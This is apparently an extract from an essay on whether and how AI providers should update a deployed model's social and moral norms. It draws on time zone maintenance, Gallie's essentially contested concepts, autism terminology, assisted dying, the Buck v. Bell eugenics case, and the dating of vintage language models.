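Keeping expired entries in the norms document, with their dates, would also be useful. The time zone database keeps past rules so that a program can work out when a meeting in 1995 took place. Similarly, dated entries could tell a model which terms a museum would have used in 1950. The document would also suit abandoned open-weight models, because someone other than the original developer could maintain it and users could add it without retraining the model. An employer could override an entry, as a company can override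 Chrome's list.

Disputed norms would be harder to enter. Eggert could rely on a cabinet decision for Lebanon, but there is no such decision on when a message to staff is too late. The document's maintainer could follow the majority in a survey, list both views and let the model mention them, or leave the subject out. Each choice would affect what the model tells a manager, and recording the minority view in a comment that the model never reads would not help the people who hold it.

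### What would stay in the weights

A program can use a place and a date to find the one time zone rule that applies, but a request for advice doesn't come with details that identify a single rule in this way. If a manager asks for help with "a quick note to the team before bed", the model has to recognise that this is a late-night message, although the request mentions neither a time nor a rule. It also has to tell a new letter from a quotation. Models learn to do this in training, and a search tool that looks for relevant entries has the same difficulty.

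The weights also determine how a model interprets the words in an entry. A provider might write that managers should contact staff only "at a reasonable hour", hoping that this rule would last longer than one that specified ten o'clock. But an old model would interpret "reasonable" by the standards in its training text. The more general an entry is, the more its meaning depends on the norms it is supposed to replace. Precise entries avoid this problem, but each covers fewer cases, so the provider would need many more, and they might conflict.

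A model also applies norms it learned in training to cases that nobody thought to include in the document. Software that relies on the time zone database has no default time for a place the database omits, but a model whose document doesn't mention condolence letters will still write one, with a learned tone and learned assumptions about grief, family and religion. The document can override some of these norms, but the rest remain in the model's weights.

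A provider could adapt Ubuntu's before-and-after test to measure how much an entry controls the model's wording. It would ask for the same 1,000 school letters with the current entry, with an entry that prescribes the older term, and with no entry. If the model uses whichever term the entry prescribes, the provider can maintain that term in the document. If many letters use the same term regardless of the entry, the weights still determine the wording and only further training will change it. The provider would have to repeat the test for each model.

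Disability terms would probably do well in this test, because the rule is short and anyone can see whether a letter follows it. The advice on late messages would need a broader test, because a model might tell the manager to wait until morning, as the entry requires, and then draft a morning message that scolds an employee for not replying overnight.

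## Whether a "normative patch" is a coherent idea

Before a provider retrains a model or edits a document that the model reads, somebody has to decide that the old advice was wrong. The OpenSSL developers could check Heartbleed against a published standard, and the time zone maintainers could read Alberta's law. A provider that wants to change a model's advice about late-night messages may have only a survey, some complaints and its own opinion, so it is unclear whether the change would repair anything.

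### What counts as a normative patch

A normative patch is a limited update meant to correct a model's outdated norms without changing its other behaviour. The provider has to specify the norm, the kinds of request it applies to, and the people whose standards have changed since training. The patch works if the model follows the newer norm on those requests and its other answers change no more than they normally vary.

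| Update | Reason for it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual update | The model gives an old or wrong fact | Compare the answer with a record |
| Safety fix | The model can cause harm, usually since its release | Repeat the requests that led to the harm |
| Normative patch | The people it serves have changed their standards | Compare the answer with a standard that somebody has chosen |
| New model | The provider wants a better or cheaper model | Compare the two models on many subjects |

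AIhub explains that people express norms as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which, unlike statements in classical logic, are not true or false. Correcting the claim that most office workers object to late messages would be a factual update. A normative patch instead changes what the model recommends or how it words a draft.

A normative patch differs from a safety fix mostly in timing. Arif and colleagues designed their prefix for safety faults in a released model, such as abusive text, which would have been a fault on the day of release. The ten o'clock advice was acceptable when the model was released. Some updates would fit both descriptions. For example, many people now regard advice to spank a misbehaving child as harmful to the child as well as old-fashioned.

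A new model brings unstated changes in norms. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values models express shift from one generation to the next. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also shifts them.

"Normative patch" does not seem to be an established term, but researchers have described parts of the idea. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) comes closest, noting extensive work on editing models' factual knowledge but little on using the same methods to change norms. Mitchell had hoped for something similar in 2023. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, developed a way for AI agents to plan around norms that change and conflict. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) addresses the technical question in its title.

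### The argument that there is nothing to patch

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A patch corrects a fault.
2. A fault is a departure from a specification that binds whoever issues the patch.
3. Contested norms have no such specification.
4. So when a model follows one side of a contested norm, there is nothing to patch.

The conclusion follows if the three claims before it are true.

Adaptive maintenance seems to contradict the claim that a patch always corrects a fault. Ubuntu's maintainers updated the clock rules for Alberta, although the old rules had been right until the province changed its policy. The sceptic can answer that this was an update, not a patch, but under the international maintenance standard, adaptive work can count as correction once the software no longer matches its environment. For example, a computer in Calgary that still puts its clock back in November shows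 the wrong time, even though nobody has changed its code.

That computer is faulty because people expect it to show the legal time in Calgary, whatever that is. The requirement is the same, but the legal time has changed. A provider could similarly promise, for example, that a model will give workplace advice by the standards of present-day offices. Advice that met this requirement in 2020 could fail it in 2026, and a patch would then correct a real fault. This answers the sceptic wherever present-day offices broadly agree. Where they disagree, the promise has no definite meaning, much as Lebanon had no single local time for a few days in 2023.

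The claim about binding specifications has a different weakness, which is that people can rewrite specifications. OpenAI may adjust either its model or its Model Spec when the two conflict. A provider could add a sentence about late messages to its behaviour document on Monday, and on Tuesday patch a model that departs from it. The sceptic would be right to object that the provider created the fault by writing the sentence, but this is also common in software. When a customer wants overtime calculated differently, the requirement changes first and the program afterwards.

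A norm update therefore involves two separate acts, adopting a norm and making the model comply with it. Making the model comply is a patch in the ordinary sense, with a stated fault and a way to test the repair. Adopting the norm is a moral decision about how people should behave, which engineering cannot justify, so a provider that calls the whole process a patch makes that decision look like a repair.

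The remaining claim, that contested norms have no specification, is false of some norms that people once disputed. Rosa's Law records a decision about disability terms by Congress, which has authority over the wording of federal law. Other disputes may never be settled this way. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use people dispute endlessly and for respectable reasons.

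People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank differently. Some people think of social justice mainly as giving individuals what they have earned, others as making sure that everyone who cooperates can live decently. What counts as success also changes unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept and has some understanding of their criteria. Gallie added two conditions to separate these concepts from plain confusion. All sides must accept the authority of some original example, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that example achieved.

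He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The championship has no points, judges or season, and the champions are whoever plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest following is "the effective champions", but supporters of the other teams can admit this and still believe their own team plays better.

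Considerate management fits much of Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. One employee thinks a considerate manager leaves people alone in the evening. Another would rather hear at ten at night about a change to the morning's plans than arrive unprepared. Gallie also requires that the rival uses derive from a shared original example, and it is less clear that these do. If the concept is contested in Gallie's sense, no general principle can show which employee is using it best, and the sceptic is right that there is no specification to find. A survey would show only which use has the most support.

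Gallie held that a good argument can still have force for people it fails to convert, and that someone who is wavering can have sound reasons for changing sides. A provider may therefore have good reasons for adopting a norm even if it cannot prove the other side wrong. But if it patches every copy of a popular model to follow one side's idea of consideration, people will encounter the other idea less often and, given Gallie's condition about rivalry, both ideas may develop less.

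The sceptic's argument succeeds against a patch that settles a contested norm on the provider's confidence alone, but not against one that brings a model into line with a norm already adopted by somebody with the standing to do so.

### What "fixed" would mean

A properly adopted norm may still be bad. Whether an update has fixed a model depends on what makes a moral claim right, and philosophers disagree about that. A poll from November 1936 helps to distinguish their views. Gallup asked Americans whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her, and 82 per cent said no, according to the extracts in *Gallups galore*.

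Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view the 82 per cent could have been wrong, in which case a model updated to agree with them would have been wrong too. An update fixes a model only if it brings the model closer to the truth, and the fact that a norm is recent is weak evidence of that.

A provider would then need some way to recognise improvement. Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* starts from widely accepted examples, such as the decline of slavery and the growing recognition of women's equal rights. It defines moral progress as betterment relative to the status quo, with no endpoint. A provider could judge that attitudes to working wives had improved without knowing what a perfect society would look like. Moral progress can consist of rightly ceasing to condemn something, which Buchanan and Powell call proper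 de-moralization. A patch for the 1936 norm would take that form.

They also distinguish the claim that a change has happened from the claim that it was an improvement. A new survey supports only the first claim. A review in The New York Review of Books objects that theories of moral progress, including Buchanan and Powell's, always defend the values of the time and place in which they were written. A provider's staff would have the same problem, since they would mostly be judging current norms by current norms.

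Moral progress in Buchanan and Powell's fullest sense also requires people to use or improve their moral capacities. If a disease died out by itself, the world would be better, but nobody would have made moral progress. A patched writing assistant might have a similar effect. If managers accepted its drafts without thinking, fewer staff would get messages at night, but the managers would not have learned why that mattered.

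Other philosophers treat norms as conventions, which people follow largely because others do. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes research by Gillian Hadfield, who sees human norms as the changing result of interactions within groups rather than a fixed ground truth. If norms are only conventions, a normative patch makes sense. It succeeds when the model matches the conventions of the group it serves, which a provider can check with a survey. But on this view the 82 per cent were not mistaken, and a model that told a married woman in 1936 to stay at home would have needed no correction until enough people changed their minds.

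Constructivists hold that the right norms are those a fair procedure would produce. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles of justice without knowing what position in society they will have. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests a related approach for AI, registering a new norm only if it demonstrably improves on another. People would judge this from the perspective of the moral community concerned. A better norm might, for example, let a group reliably reach better outcomes.

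This could be practical in a single office. Managers and staff could discuss late messages, vote in secret, and agree to send none after 8 p.m. except in emergencies. A provider that built this rule into the office's assistant would have fixed the assistant by this standard. The millions of people who use a popular model have held no such discussion, so the provider would have to guess what they would agree to, and that guess would carry less authority than an actual agreement.

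A provider does not have to settle this debate before changing a word, because whether a term is disrespectful depends largely on convention, meaning how people take it. The choice between the theories matters more when a norm affects somebody's rights or body.

### "Autistic person" and "person with autism"

Some people say "person with autism" to put the person before the diagnosis, and others say "autistic person" because they regard autism as part of who someone is. Opinions differ within each group, but many autistic adults prefer "autistic person", while many professionals and some parents learned to write "person with autism" as the respectful form.

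Suppose somebody reports that an old model always writes "person with autism" instead of "autistic person". The report would look much like the teacher's, but both expressions are in current use among the people they describe. A patch that swapped one for the other would favour one current norm over another rather than correct an outdated one. Knowing which expression most people prefer helps a little, and a majority of autistic adults has a better claim to decide than a majority of all English speakers, whose usage settled the spelling of Kyiv. But no majority can decide how a particular pupil wants to be described.

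A narrower patch would make sense. The old model may have learned from style guides of its time that "autistic person" is disrespectful, and may change the phrase when a user writes it. The provider could define the fault as overriding a preference expressed by the user or the person described. It could then send the model 200 requests, half stating each preference, and count the drafts that ignored the stated preference. People who disagree about which term is better could accept this correction without changing their views. The provider would still have to choose and disclose a default for text such as a general leaflet, where nobody has expressed a preference.

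### Assisted dying

Whether assisted dying is legal has a definite answer in each country, but whether it is moral does not. Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed doctors to end a patient's life on request under strict conditions, while Polish law makes this a crime. When a law changes, a provider can correct the model's legal information for that place from the day the change takes effect. The provider should also expect reversals. A law allowing euthanasia came into force in Australia's Northern Territory in 1996, and the federal parliament overturned it in 1997.

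These records do not show whether assisted dying is right. A law can permit it without obliging anyone to approve of it, and a parliament may forbid it against the opinion of most voters. People on both sides appeal to compassion and human dignity but understand them differently, as Gallie would expect. A provider that changed a model's moral view from country to country, and after every vote, would be treating legality as approval.

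Models from different periods already answer moral questions differently. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a language model trained on English text from before 1931, on 12 moral topics, including capital punishment and interracial marriage. Each model completed the same sentences about 25 times. The two took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics, though the researchers had chosen topics they knew to be contested. Talkie's answers on euthanasia fell on both sides. In 94 of 300 answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, and the researchers had to restrict its replies to get a verdict.

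A provider might want an old model to show the same reserve by setting out the arguments and leaving the judgment to the user. That patch would be coherent because the provider could state the rule and test it, but not everyone would consider it neutral. Someone who regards assisted dying as killing may object when a model presents it as one option among several, and a Dutch patient who qualifies for it may find the model's reserve unhelpful.

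### A model kept current in 1927

A provider can at least see that people disagree about autism and assisted dying. Disagreement may be harder to see when most of the official evidence points one way. Suppose language models had existed in the 1920s and a conscientious provider kept one up to date.

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let the state sterilise people in its institutions if officials judged them to have hereditary "feeble-mindedness" or certain other conditions. The test case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman who had become pregnant, by her own account after a rape. On 2 May 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell*. In the majority opinion, Holmes (1927) wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination.

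The provider would have found plenty of support for an update. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* describes wide press praise for the decision, and *Time* magazine called opponents of eugenics "sentimentalists". The entry in a norms document could have given an exact date, cited the Supreme Court as evidence, and applied only to patients in state institutions. A superintendent who asked about a patient would then have received a recommendation to sterilise. The patch would have made the model much worse despite being limited, testable and well documented.

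American states sterilised 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927, and almost 28,000 in the decade after the ruling. The Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* puts the eventual total above 60,000, under laws in 33 states, while *Why Buck v. Bell Still Matters* (Harris, 2020) puts it above 70,000. Historians have since found evidence that neither Buck nor her daughter had any mental illness. The daughter made her school's honour roll a year before she died, aged eight.

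The written record might also have satisfied a provider checking for a fair procedure. Holmes listed the notice, the hearing and the rights of appeal, and found that officials had followed the law scrupulously. But Buck's own lawyer supported sterilisation and had sat on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses. A provider that checked only that each step took place would have missed that nobody had seriously argued her side.

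Opinion at the time was more divided than the ruling suggested. Many scientists and sociologists recognised that the evidence linking crime to heredity was weak. Harris writes that Holmes revived a fading eugenics movement, and Cohen writes in *Imbeciles* that Holmes's opinion gave it a constitutional blessing. In 1929 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who did not rule out wider sterilisation in future, warned against passing off moral disapproval as science. Pope Pius XI criticised eugenics in December 1930. A model whose output still described this dispute would have served the superintendent better than the updated one.

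Waiting for an official reversal would not have helped much either. Virginia repealed its law in 1974 and its governor apologised in 2002, but the Supreme Court has never overturned the decision.

Buchanan and Powell use eugenics as a case study of moral regression. Eugenicists warned that people with supposedly inferior heredity were reproducing faster than others and would destroy civilisation. They compared these people to carriers of disease and argued that the emergency justified setting aside ordinary rights. Buchanan and Powell observe that those who turn the public against a group often exploit people's habit of deferring to doctors, scientists and teachers. A trusted language model in 1927 would have been one more expert to defer to. Buchanan and Powell also think that further progress towards justice is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable, so a provider cannot assume that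 a newer norm is a better one.

If norms are purely conventions and the ruling reflected public opinion, then the 1927 update fixed the model. That implication is a strong reason not to rely on convention alone when people's bodies or rights are at stake.

Leaving the model alone would also have been unsafe, because a model that kept the norms it learned in 1927 could have gone on recommending sterilisation into the 1970s and beyond. It would be better to require stronger reasons for an update that removes protection from a group than for one that changes a word. If the supporters of a change describe people as a burden or a contagion, or claim that an emergency overrides their rights, the provider could hold the update back until outsiders have examined the evidence. This would sometimes delay a justified change, such as quarantine advice in a real epidemic.

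### Who may change a norm for everyone

The provider in 1927 would have made its mistake for all its users at once, and a provider today could do the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that providers decide alone on changes to the models they serve, under rights they reserve in their terms of use. They announce the changes, if at all, in documents they can edit at any time. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, says that a private company picks one rule for its chatbot when others would be equally plausible, and asks whether this is ideal for systems that matter so much to society.

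Norms usually change unevenly. One office stops late messages, another tries the same rule and drops it, and people can compare the results. If a few firms updated the models that most managers use, a new norm could reach thousands of offices in the same week, before anyone had seen how it worked. Buchanan and Powell say they deliberately avoid suggesting that an elite should guide humanity towards moral progress, because people have often misused claims to moral expertise.

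This objection applies to much more than patches. Providers change many norms whenever they replace a model, and keeping an old norm also affects every user. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* points out that even incremental updates, which can alter a model substantially, attract little attention. If a patch named one norm, people would at least know what the firm had meant to change.

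A published change log would help most if it included measurements. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple one for comparing version t of a system with the next version:

D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here x is a request from a fixed test set, and g is the kind of outcome each version gives, such as answering or refusing. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. If 30 of 1,000 requests go from an answer to a refusal and the rest stay the same, D is 0.03. A change may be an improvement, so the comparison only shows which requests people should inspect.

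In this form the measure would miss the change in advice about late messages. Both the old and new models answer the manager, so D is 0 even if the advice has reversed. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of answers as well. A provider could let g record whether the draft tells the manager to wait until morning, and let it record other features of answers on unrelated subjects. It could then publish one figure for late messages and others for the unrelated subjects. If the patch succeeded, the figure for late messages should be high, and the others should be no higher than for two runs of the old version.

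Users could also choose whether to accept an update, which is reasonable when the choice mainly affects them, such as keeping an old-fashioned style for letters to a friend. Keeping earlier versions would let the provider reverse a mistaken update, but not its consequences. For example, restoring the 1926 version would not have helped anyone whom a superintendent had already sterilised.

Change logs, user choice and preserved versions make a norm update easier to see and contest, but they do not give a firm the authority to issue it. The firm's claim to that authority is strongest when it carries out a decision people have made about their own affairs, such as an office's rule on messages, and weakest when it takes one side in a dispute among its users. In such a dispute, it would usually do better to have the model explain both views.

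### Leaving a model alone and labelling its date

A provider without the authority to update a norm can leave the model as it is and tell people how old it is. Some developers build models with old norms on purpose. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with training cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, one of which produced antisemitic stereotypes when prompted with a period phrase about Jews. The paper argues that suppressing such output would make the models less useful for historical research.

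Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) summarises an essay arguing that language models are historical texts. On that view, a label on a model serves roughly the same purpose as a publication date on a book. Readers of an 1859 etiquette manual do not expect the publisher to revise it, but they need to know when it came out.

A model is harder to date than a book. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) intended Talkie to contain no information from after 1930, but some later text got into its training data, so it has a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations. To train it for conversation, they used old reference books, including an 1859 etiquette manual and a 1900 letter-writing guide. They then used a 2026 Claude model to judge its answers during further training, and they acknowledge that this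 influenced its behaviour. Talkie's conversational style therefore comes from several periods, and the 1930 date describes only one of its sources.

Someone other than the developer could partly check a date by measuring how well a model predicts text from different years. *A Language Model from 1913* measures this in bits per byte, which rise as text becomes harder to predict. Talkie's base version scored 1.138 on text from before its cutoff and 1.605 on later text, which is 41 per cent higher. Meta's Llama 3.1, with a 2023 cutoff, showed almost the same increase. The method dates a model's general knowledge and language, so it would not show when the developer last trained the model's advice on conduct.

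Users also cannot rely on the model to tell them its cutoff date, so the label has to come from outside the model. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, said the model was not yet capable enough to work out the date itself. Talkie's makers warn in their announcement that the model reflects the culture and values of its texts and can produce offensive output.

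There is some evidence that people can learn from a model when they know how old it is. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. The researchers first told participants what text the model had learned from and checked that they understood. Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Ratings of people today barely changed in either group.

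The researchers wanted to correct the common belief that people used to be more moral, and Talkie did this better than GPT-5.5. They did not test whether participants adopted any of Talkie's views, or what would have happened if participants had not been told its age. The models differed in style and ability as well as date, so the effect may not come from the old norms alone.

Those participants knew they were consulting an old source and were curious about it. A manager who wants a quick draft has little reason to think about how old the assistant's norms are, even with a date on the screen. A date also wouldn't help the job applicants a company rejects in 2032 using a 2024 model, because they would never see it.
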